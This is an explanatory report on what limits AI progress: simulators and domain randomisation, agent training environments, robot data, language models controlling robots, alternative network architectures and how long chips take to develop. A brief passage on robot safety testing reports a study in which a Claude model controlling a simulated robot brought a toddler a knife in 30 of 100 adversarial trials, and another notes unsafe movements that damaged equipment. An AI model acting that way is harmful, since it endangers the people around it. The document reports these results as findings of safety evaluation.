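A policy can learn to depend on a simulator's mistakes. If the simulated floor grips too well, for example, the robot may learn a gait that makes it slip on a real one. *Booster Gym* (2025), a framework for training humanoids, uses Isaac Gym despite its less accurate contact forces and trains policies in a way meant to limit the effect of those inaccuracies.

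Domain randomisation trains the policy in many slightly wrong simulators instead of one. Each episode uses new random values for properties such as friction, weight, motor delay and lighting, and training maximises the policy's average reward across all of them, so the policy can't rely on any particular value. If the real values fall within the ranges used in training, the real robot is another variation of the kind the policy was trained to handle.

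OpenAI measured the benefit of randomisation in 2018 with a robot hand that turned a block to show a requested face. A policy trained with randomisation managed a median of 13 turns in a row on the real hand, while one trained without it managed none. Randomised training took about 100 years of simulated practice instead of about three, and the extra practice made up for not knowing the real hand's exact properties. OpenAI gathered the 100 years of practice in 50 hours with 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs.

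This works less well when the designers don't know what to vary. Simulating a walking robot mostly requires a reasonable model of how feet contact the ground. Folding a towel involves thousands of changing contacts between soft surfaces, and varying the friction does not help much if the simulator bends cloth incorrectly.

### Software projects as environments

Agents based on language models can practise on a computer, often in the real environment rather than a simulation. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton published SWE-bench, which turns past repairs to software into tasks. The agent gets a description of a fault and a copy of the code from before a programmer fixed it. It reads and edits files and runs commands, and then a program runs the project's tests. The agent succeeds if the tests that the original repair fixed now pass and the others still pass.

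The code is free, but getting it to run takes work because every old project needs the right versions of other software. SWE-Gym (2024), a set of 2,438 training tasks, took about 200 hours of human labour, or about five minutes per task, and 10,000 processor-core hours. SWE-smith (2025) used programs and language models to introduce faults into working code, which produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. A model with 32 billion weights, trained on about 5,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, solved 40% of the problems in a checked version of SWE-bench. Scores also rose when the training tasks came from more projects.

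Environments for broader tasks cost more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. These include imitations of workplace software, where someone has to decide what counts as doing a task well.

Results from DeepSeek suggest that the kind of environment matters as well as the number. The December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes more than 1,800 artificial environments with 85,000 tasks. Training on these tasks improved the model's use of unfamiliar tools, but training only on coding and web search did not. So a laboratory can't just keep adding the tasks that are easiest to check.

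The checks used to grade agents' work are often poor. In 2024, OpenAI paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68% of them based on the reviews, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests rejected valid repairs. An agent trained on such tasks can be penalized for correct work. Better environments therefore depend partly on expert judgement, which laboratories can't copy as easily as code.

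### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton made the broadest case for this kind of learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes the proposal as a move from human data to systems that learn through their own interactions. Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, while an agent's own experience grows as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more.

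David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from signals in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of from people's opinions of each answer. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, objected that imitation and experience are less opposed than this suggests, because training on human text gives a model enough ability to earn some rewards, and reinforcement learning can build on that ability. AlphaProof also fits Patel's view, since it started from human proofs.

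A proof checker can check millions of attempts a day, while an exercise plan may take months to change someone's heart rate. AlphaProof's thousandfold growth in data came from an environment that is fast, exact and easy to copy, so it is weak evidence that experience will become plentiful in medicine or housework.

### Why robot data is scarce

People filled the web with text because they wanted to read it, but nobody had a similar reason to record the exact movements and forces of a hand washing dishes. Videos show movement but not the commands a particular robot would need to repeat it, and robots differ in their arms, cameras and grippers. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person remotely controls a robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings.

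Recording robot demonstrations is slow. Google used 13 robots for 17 months to record about 130,000, or roughly 20 per robot per day. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts how Google then trained a vision-language model on that many demonstrations to produce RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and an instruction into positions for the gripper. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. Much of what RT-2 knew about objects came from web text and pictures, so it needed far fewer demonstrations than a robot starting from nothing.

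Later in 2023, Google and 33 academic laboratories pooled their recordings in Open X-Embodiment, which contained over a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. But more data did not always help. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA, a model trained on part of the collection, improved when its developers removed one large dataset. In the paper's own experiments, the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each.

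### How performance grows with hours

Recent collections of robot data are much larger. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of real work by two-armed robots, and success rates on real robots rose consistently. This is good evidence that a lack of data was limiting those robots, though it doesn't show whether the gains would continue at 200,000 hours.

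Two other groups did not need a robot for every hour of data. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) assembled about 38,100 hours from open robot datasets and first-person videos of people, whose movements it converted into robot movements with some errors. It concludes that the data barrier may be lower than people commonly assume. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers with cameras, which let people record tasks at home or at work without a robot.

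Five hundred people could record 100,000 hours of movement, more than 11 years' worth, in five 40-hour weeks. So this kind of robot data is expensive but not inherently slow to collect. A company that believed in the approach could have paid for the data years earlier, much as Fei-Fei Li could label ImageNet once she had enough workers.

A robot trained on more hours of varied tasks may still be clumsy. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth, which is coping with new objects and rooms, from depth, which is the precision of a physical skill. It argues that the two are largely independent, so a robot can learn to understand many more instructions without getting better at fitting a plug into a socket. Precision depends on demonstrations of precise work. The person Scientific American interviewed had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require force sensors, but found that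 the company Physical Intelligence managed them with cameras and more demonstrations.

The newest large VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's most capable according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order with 96% success. A second Google model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google did not publish the number of attempts, and repeating one task in a factory is much easier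 than working in a different kitchen every day.

### Can general models do without robot data?

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But no model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put a total of five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

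A comparison with specialised robot models shows a similar split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra through 2,100 simulated episodes with two robot arms. It chose every target position itself, and fixed software converted these into joint movements. These are its success rates beside those of two specialised models, including the one with over 100,000 hours of data:

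| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| New objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 13.9% |

Astra had the highest average of all the systems compared, including 40 specialised ones, but it received written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring, which the specialised models did not. General training helped it a lot in working out what to do and much less in doing it precisely, which fits the distinction between breadth and depth.

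General models may also have learned from robot data that their makers have not disclosed. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) suspects that laboratories are now training them specifically for robots. Across 21 models, skill at coding mostly predicts skill at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above that trend. On Playground's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so the excess is worth a factor of

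10^(382/400) ≈ 9

Playground sells robot evaluations and has no direct evidence about how GPT-6 Astra was trained. Williams suggests another possible cause, a jump in spatial reasoning that also let GPT-6 Astra build detailed 3D models of houses and machines. If that is the cause, practice with design software replaced some of the robot data.

Real robots have been harder to control than simulated ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76% of attempts on one simulated benchmark, but *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports only 40% on real robots without demonstrations. Zhang's group stopped its real-world tests after unsafe movements damaged the equipment. In a later pilot study, *VICTR* (2026) gave Astra ten demonstrations of each task and found that it planned well, but specialised policies were still better at the physical movements.

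Small amounts of the right information can make a large difference, though. Zhou's group raised Astra's success at five difficult simulated tasks from 64% to 86% by showing it a demonstration as pictures, written steps and a list of movements. On other tasks, written readings from touch sensors raised success from 14% to 50%. But when Zhang's group gave Astra one demonstration per task, success fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, possibly because Astra copied positions that didn't suit the new scene. The groups used different tasks and formats, so these results don't show how much a demonstration helps in general.

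Speed is the other obstacle. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that balancing a legged robot by direct control takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models tested managed fewer than one. Researchers get around this by pausing the simulator while the model computes its response. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot needed 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, almost three hours in total, for a 30-second run. A physical robot that is losing its balance can't wait that long. Faster chips would help, but many systems instead let the general model choose the next goal and leave the movements to a small, fast policy. That policy still needs to be trained with demonstrations or in simulation.

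General models could help make that training data. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build new simulated environments, and a slow model's successful attempts could also serve as demonstrations for a fast one. Such demonstrations are still expensive for the hardest real tasks. Playground reports about $115 in model use and 30 minutes per completed task, so 1,000 demonstrations would cost $115,000 and take one robot 500 hours. If recent progress continues, Playground projects that each completed task will cost about $12 and take three minutes within a year. At that price, a laboratory with enough robots could produce a lot of robot data by spending money on computing instead of human operators.

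### Learned world simulators

A learned world simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. It learns from recordings, so engineers don't have to program the physics of cloth or water. A robot can use it to predict the results of several plans and carry out the one with the best predicted result. The robot can also practise in the simulator.

A world model can greatly reduce the real practice a robot needs. In 2022 a group at Berkeley used one to teach a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk with only an hour of real practice and no hand-built simulator. The robot learned from its real movements and then practised on movements predicted by the model. The hour of real practice was still essential because the model had no other source of information about the robot.

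The model needs more recordings for more varied tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained world models on demonstrations from many kinds of real robot and found that predictions, and plans based on them, improved predictably with model size and the amount of data. It also cites Dyna-2, a model trained on a million hours of human and robot video. World models thus reduce the need for robot data by replacing some of it with ordinary video and compute. They can't eliminate it, since a model trained without data on how a certain gripper holds a wet glass can only extrapolate from similar cases. A policy trained on wrong predictions will learn to depend on them, as it does with errors in an ordinary simulator.

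### Measurements that take real time

Even a robot trained entirely in simulation needs real-world tests, because its makers can't otherwise know whether the simulation was accurate. Written tests are a poor substitute for these. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that Claude models nearly always behaved well in written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. In tests designed to provoke failures, one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

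High reliability takes many trials to demonstrate. If a robot completes n tasks without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that it breaks fewer than one plate in 10,000, they would need 30,000 successful attempts in a row. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours with one robot or ten hours with 100, and they may have to start again whenever they change the policy.

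Extra robots don't shorten tests of slow processes. A company that wants to know whether a rubber fingertip will survive two years of 40-hour weeks can run it day and night and finish the same number of hours in about six months. But rubber also hardens with age, and testers who use heat to speed up ageing have to assume that heat has the same effect as time.

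## Which alternatives to today's neural networks could run on today's chips?

Research on a new kind of network may need only the chips that laboratories already own. State-space models and text diffusion models, two alternatives to the ordinary language model, run well on GPUs. Spiking networks and networks with sparse, irregular connections also run on GPUs, but they leave most of the chip's capacity unused. The advantages of analog chips, thermodynamic chips and what Geoffrey Hinton calls "mortal computation" come from devices that work differently from a GPU.

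### State-space models

A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. A state-space model, like a recurrent network, keeps only a state of fixed size, but it updates the state in a simpler way:

new state = decay × old state + contribution of the new token

The update only multiplies the old state and adds to it, so a program can merge consecutive steps in pairs, as Danieli's group did, and train on a whole text in parallel.

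Researchers have repeatedly redesigned these models to make them faster. An early version, S4, could rotate the state as well as shrink it. Mamba, from 2023, only shrank it, with a separate decay for each number in the state. It also let the decay depend on the token, so the input determined how much of the state was kept. This helped with language, but the calculation didn't use the GPU's matrix multiplication units. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) replaced the separate decays with a single one. The new model, Mamba-2, could then process a stretch of text with a few matrix multiplications, which made its core layer two to eight times faster than Mamba's. The change slightly reduced what the model could express.

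According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), the simplifications that led to Mamba-2 left it unable to solve problems such as telling whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The model's state should flip at each 1, but multiplying it by a decay factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink it. Mamba-2 therefore does no better than guessing, although a single-layer LSTM can solve the problem. The simplifications had hardly lowered language scores, so the loss was easy to miss from those scores alone. Mamba-3 restores the ability to flip the state by rotating it, with a formula that transformers already use to encode word positions, and it solves such problems almost perfectly on the same GPUs.

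In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a general habit of rewriting problems as chains of matrix multiplications to benefit from existing chips and software. With state-space models, for example, the GPU influenced which version researchers developed, and for a while that version was worse at keeping track of things. The better version could also run on GPUs, but it mainly needed a formula that took less computation.

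Writing text is still inefficient. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the state from memory, and Lahoti and colleagues calculate that it does only about 2.5 operations per byte fetched. An H100 could do about 295 in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle during this step. Processing many texts together doesn't help, because each has its own state. One variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much arithmetic on each state in about the same time, though it is slower to train. With 1.5 billion weights, it scored 2.2 percentage points higher on average than a transformer trained in the same way.

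Much larger models combine state-space layers with attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion weights, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA reports that it matches the accuracy of three other large open models and produces text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. However, the models differ in size and ran on different software.

The attention layers are needed whatever the chip, because a state of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long enough text, whereas attention can look up any earlier token. Researchers can measure how much this matters by training models with and without attention layers, using equal compute, and testing how well each finds one fact in longer and longer documents.

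### Text diffusion models

An ordinary language model writes one token per pass through the network, from left to right. A text diffusion model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and improves the whole block over several passes. It learns to do this by restoring tokens that have been corrupted in real text. Because the network predicts many tokens at once, they may not fit together. If a forecast could end in "heavy rain" or "bright sunshine", the model may write "bright rain", and a later pass has to fix it.

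This way of writing suits a GPU that serves one user. An ordinary model makes the chip fetch its weights again for every token, and the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that works on 256 tokens per pass, which takes the GPU only 3.2 times as long as a pass for one token. It finishes an average of 19.74 tokens per pass, and a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds, so one H100 produces

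19.74 ÷ 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

Gemma 4, the ordinary model that Google started from, generates 204 tokens a second, or 303 with a method that guesses several tokens ahead. With about 32 users at once, it becomes faster than the diffusion model because the chip can use the weights it fetches to generate tokens for many users. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) points out that only chips built for the purpose had previously exceeded 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. In this case, a new algorithm made that speed possible without such a chip.

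DiffusionGemma is faster than Gemma 4 but less accurate. It solved 69% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 88% for Gemma 4. It also depends on the older approach, because Google made it by retraining Gemma 4 instead of starting from random weights. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, converted a model with 100 billion weights in a similar way. They write that diffusion models trained from scratch still lag behind, largely because they have had less training data and less mature software.

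An influential earlier study found that diffusion language models needed about 16 times as much training compute as ordinary autoregressive ones. To test this gap, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 small models on the same text and counted operations instead of hours. With the same kind of scoring as the earlier study, they got a factor of 17.8. That scoring assumes that the model fills in tokens in random order. When the group scored the same models in the order the models actually use, most confident token first, the factor fell to 12.8.

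Better designs that generate text in blocks of 32 tokens reduced the gap to 7.8, and blocks of four reduced it to 3.0. Part of that improvement comes from making the diffusion model more like an ordinary language model, since the two are the same when each block is one token. Small blocks also give up some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive. The remaining gap is in the number of operations, so it isn't caused by GPUs. Wang's study is a good example of how to judge a rival approach, because about a third of the original disadvantage turned out to come from the way people had measured it.

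### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time while the total slowly leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, which is a 1, and resets. Otherwise it sends nothing. On a neuromorphic chip, built for such networks, a neuron does work only when a spike arrives, and it can add a weight instead of multiplying by it.

A GPU gains almost nothing from the silence. Suppose that 10% of the neurons fire at a given moment. Qin (2026), in *Collapse or Preserve*, considers a processor that handles numbers in groups of 32 and can skip a group only if all of them are zero. If the spikes are independent, the share of groups it can skip is

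0.9³² ≈ 3.4%

so 90% of the inputs are zero but the chip could avoid at most 3.4% of the work. Qin tried five ways of speeding up a spiking layer on an Apple M3 Max. The three that tried to use the zeros were all slower than the ordinary calculation, one of them about a hundred times slower. Weak code may explain some of that, since it was competing with Apple's highly tuned software, but better code would not remove the 3.4% limit.

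Another drawback is that GPU programs usually store each spike as a full floating-point number, according to *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026). Training is also slow and takes a lot of memory because the program has to create a copy of the network for every time step, according to *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025).

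The usual workaround for these problems is to remove the timing. Qin added several time steps together before each calculation, which made a network for handwritten digits up to 13.8 times faster and slightly more accurate. But merging just two steps at a time reduced accuracy on recordings of hand gestures from 96.3% to 91.3%, because the order of events in those recordings carries information.

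In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a model with 76 billion weights on a similar principle. On a GPU, its neurons pass on whole numbers that represent spike counts, and only a neuromorphic chip would expand these into separate events. The model performs about as well as comparable open transformers, but the group made it by converting an open transformer, so its accuracy is weak evidence that spiking networks can learn language well from scratch. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) gives two reasons why standard spiking neurons are hard to train at scale. They don't run in parallel well enough for GPUs, and their spikes carry too little information for stable training. A better chip would solve the first problem but not the second.

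The energy savings are also uncertain. *SpikON* (2026) describes an accelerator for training spiking networks that is 42.7 times as energy-efficient as an NVIDIA A40 GPU, but only 1.4 times as fast. Both devices were running spiking networks, so the efficiency figure doesn't show how much energy spiking saves compared with an ordinary network. For SpikingBrain2.0, a simulated chip that used spikes needed 46.5% less power than one that used ordinary 8-bit numbers, which would be a useful saving but a much smaller one.

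Researchers without a neuromorphic chip often estimate energy use by counting operations. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) does this by running the network on a GPU, recording what share of neurons fire, and reducing the next layer's operation count in proportion. This method can make spiking networks look far more efficient than they are. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that these operations used only 1% of the energy in one spiking network. If that is typical, reducing the operation count can save at most 1% of the energy. A fair estimate has to include the energy used to move data and update every neuron's running total.

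### Networks with scattered connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make networks that people could understand by training transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The part of the network that handled a simple task was about one-sixteenth the size of its counterpart in an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers call such sparse models extremely inefficient to train and use, and doubt that these models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

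How much of a chip's capacity a pruned network wastes depends on how regularly its zero weights are arranged. NVIDIA's chips have special support for matrices in which two of every four weights are zero, which halves the multiplications. *SlideSparse* (2026) measured a speed-up of 1.79 times on an H100 for very large matrices, but a slowdown for small ones. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested zeros arranged in square blocks on an older GPU. Specially written code ran 1.49 times as fast as ordinary multiplication with blocks of 16 by 16 weights, and 2.33 times as fast with blocks of 64 by 64. PyTorch's standard code for blocks was slower than ordinary multiplication at every size tested.

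Irregular zeros are much harder to exploit, but software for them is also improving. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents code for matrices in which 50% to 70% of the weights are zero, in an irregular pattern. It describes this code as the first to beat ordinary multiplication on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the kind that data centres use.

Networks with scattered nonzero weights look much better when measured by operation count than by running time. When Gao and colleagues made a network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss improved. The larger network got more out of each useful multiplication, although a GPU that also multiplies by the zeros would take longer to run it. One would expect this result if the idea loses because of the hardware. However, the training method calculates corrections for all the weights, including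 the zeros, so even a chip that skipped zeros perfectly would save much less in training than in running the trained network.

### Analog and thermodynamic chips

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device in a grid. The inputs are voltages on the rows. The current through each device equals voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire:

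current in a column = sum of (voltage × conductance)

This is the weighted sum a neuron computes, and the grid calculates it for a whole layer at once without fetching any weights. But the devices are imprecise, their conductance drifts, and converting currents back into digital numbers takes energy.

In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five analog chips and came close to the accuracy of the digital version. In 2025 Julian Büchel and colleagues, also at IBM, prepared language models with up to about 4 billion weights for analog chips by adding simulated noise during training. In simulation, the models did about as well as digital ones with weights rounded to four bits. Researchers can therefore use GPUs to test whether a network tolerates analog errors, but the energy saving depends on the finished chip, including its converters.

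Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical fluctuations that other chips suppress. Their circuits settle into random states with chosen probabilities, which is useful for methods that need many random samples. The start-up Normal Computing published a prototype with eight coupled circuits in 2025 and used it to invert small matrices. That year another start-up, Extropic, used simulation and a model of its chip's energy use to estimate that its design could generate simple pictures of clothing, 28 pixels square, with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. A GPU can simulate the random circuits with random numbers, so researchers can already test whether the method works on harder pictures, as it must for the energy saving to matter much.

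### Mortal computation

Anyone can copy a digital network's weights to another chip and get the same behaviour, so what the network has learned isn't lost when its machine fails. In a 2022 paper, Hinton proposed giving up this ability to copy weights. If a network learns to use the quirks of one particular device, manufacturers no longer have to make every device identical, and the hardware could be very cheap and use little power. But the weights would be useless on any other device, so what the network had learned would be lost when its device failed. Another device could acquire it only through training, for example by learning to imitate the first one's answers.

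Backpropagation is a poor fit for such a device because it needs an exact description of the calculation it is correcting. Hinton suggests the forward-forward algorithm, which makes two forward passes instead of one forward and one back. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, which requires no description of what the other layers compute. Hinton ran both methods on the same ordinary digital computer. Forward-forward came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits but was slower and did somewhat worse on small photographs. Differences in hardware therefore don't explain these results.

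A researcher with GPUs could also simulate 100 devices, each with its own fixed errors that are hidden from the learning method. If the method can't train most of them, it is unlikely to work on real devices either. Success would be less conclusive, because a real device may have faults that the simulation leaves out.

### Working with GPUs alone

The amount of computing needed to test these approaches varies enormously. Wang's study took about 136,000 GPU-hours, or 80 per model, which is within reach of a well-funded laboratory. State-space and diffusion models are therefore fully open to research on existing chips. If a spiking or scattered network used the chip a hundredth as efficiently, the same number of GPU-hours would train 17 models instead of 1,700. That could be enough to see whether such a network can learn at all, but not to tune it as thoroughly as its rivals. Research on analog,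 thermodynamic and mortal computation would have to rely mostly on simulation, which can rule out a bad learning method but cannot prove that a device would save energy.

The approaches that are easiest to study on GPUs are also the closest to the present paradigm. State-space and diffusion models are still neural networks that learn from the same text by backpropagation, and researchers judge them by much the same tests. A laboratory that ranks ideas by their speed on a GPU will tend to find more ideas of this kind. It could partly correct for this by reserving some chip time for small tests of slow methods and judging those methods by operation count instead of speed.

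## How long does it take to get chips for a new approach?

A laboratory whose method leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused could have a chip designed for that method. If an existing factory can make the chip, the project usually takes two to three years from the first plans to working machines in a data centre. Building more factory capacity takes three to five years, and developing a new kind of device takes ten to twenty. AI tools have begun to shorten the design work, but nobody has shown a similar gain in manufacturing.

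### From specification to working chip

The work starts with a specification of what the chip must calculate, how fast, and with how much memory and power. Engineers then describe the circuits in code, specifying what numbers the chip stores and what it does to them at each clock tick. Software translates this code into logic gates.

Verification means looking for mistakes in the design before anyone manufactures it. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 585 years, so engineers combine selected tests with mathematical proofs. Meanwhile, layout engineers decide where the gates and wires go, so that every signal arrives on time.

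At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to a factory, which makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip. Silicon wafers then go through as many as 1,400 steps. In 2021 the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that this takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, plus up to six weeks for packaging and testing. When the first samples arrive, engineers look for faults, write the software and check that the chip is reliable enough to use in large numbers.

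Companies rarely publish the time and cost of each stage. These are rough figures for an advanced AI chip:

| Stage | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3 to 9 months | A small team of senior engineers |
| Logic design and verification | 6 to 12 months | Most of the engineering budget |
| Physical layout | 3 to 6 months, partly overlapping with verification | Engineers and design software |
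| Tape-out and masks | A few weeks | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Fabrication | 3 to 5 months | About $20,000 per wafer |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Often thousands of dollars per chip, mostly for memory |
| Software and qualification | 6 to 12 months | Another large engineering team |

About 60 chips of the largest size fit on one wafer, so the silicon in each costs only a few hundred dollars. Most of the money goes toward designing the first chip.

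Hooker wrote in 2020 that a next-generation chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. The time has not changed much. According to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*, a trade-press article on OpenAI's first chip, an advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months, and often longer. Costs for the most advanced chips are far higher than Hooker's range. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that a complex design on a 3-nanometre process, the generation now used for leading AI chips, costs about $590 million, including software. A simpler chip on an older process costs much less.

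A fault that gets past verification can add months, because the designers may need new masks and another manufacturing run, called a respin. In a 2024 industry survey for Siemens, only 14% of projects needed no respin, and 75% finished late.

### How Google built a chip in 15 months

Google's first TPU is the best-known example of a chip developed quickly. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months.

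Google's TPU team saved time by leaving features out. The TPU only ran trained networks, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. The chip came on a card that plugged into existing servers, which sent it instructions so that it did not have to fetch its own. The control circuits took up just 2% of the chip. The engineers left support for skipping zero weights to a later version because it would have taken too long. They also used a 28-nanometre process, although the Intel processor they compared the TPU with was already made on a 22-nanometre process.

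Some of these choices slowed the chip. Four of the six applications Google tested spent much of their time waiting for memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the faster memory from a GPU of the time would have tripled the speed the TPU achieved. Even so, the TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as that GPU or the Intel processor.

Google took much longer to decide that it needed a chip than the 15 months it then spent engineering one. Its engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could use it ran at almost no extra cost on spare capacity in the data centres. In 2013 they projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force Google to double those data centres. The delay before 2013 was therefore mostly due to low demand.

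### What OpenAI's nine months leave out

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, and said it had worked with Broadcom to take the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any comparable advanced chip. Like the first TPU, Jalapeño runs trained models.

The nine months cover only part of the project. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that work, including hiring the team, began in mid-2024 and that the chip taped out about 16 months later, in November 2025. By late August 2026 the engineers had worked with real chips for three months, which implies that samples arrived around May. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an OpenAI timeline in which software was running on the chip in early 2026, so the samples may have arrived earlier.

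In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) put the planned start of deployment at the end of the year, with production checks still under way. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most chips arriving near the end of the year. On this schedule, the chips would start doing useful work about two and a half years after the project began and would deliver most of their benefit after more than three years.

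NVIDIA also had to go through the later stages, despite its experience. According to Shan and colleagues, its Rubin chip reached tape-out in October 2025, and the first systems were starting to ship to customers ten months later, in August 2026.

Jalapeño will have taken about 22 months to go from the start of detailed design to a data centre, seven months longer than the first TPU. But it is much harder to make, because it uses a 3-nanometre process, needs stacks of advanced memory mounted beside the processor, and has to work in systems of up to 2,048 chips. Design tools have improved, but designs have also become more complicated, which may be why development times have changed so little since 2020.

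### Factories, lithography machines and memory

A new design can use an existing production line only if the line has room. Otherwise its owner must outbid other customers or wait for a new factory. Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for a factory in 2017. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said its three factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion. It had announced the first in May 2020, and production there began in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about 32 months from the start of construction to mass production.

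The most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct the light onto the wafer, because a glass lens would absorb it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. They cost about $200 million each, and the newest type costs nearly twice that. ASML sold between 40 and 55 a year from 2023 to 2025. A chipmaker with unlimited money could not quickly get hundreds more, because ASML's suppliers would first have to expand.

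In 2026 memory is an even more obvious constraint. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed close to the processor and linked to it by thousands of short connections. Jalapeño has 216 gibibytes of it. The manufacturer Micron has said that one generation of this memory takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Making more memory for AI therefore leaves considerably less for phones and PCs. In December 2026 Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity.

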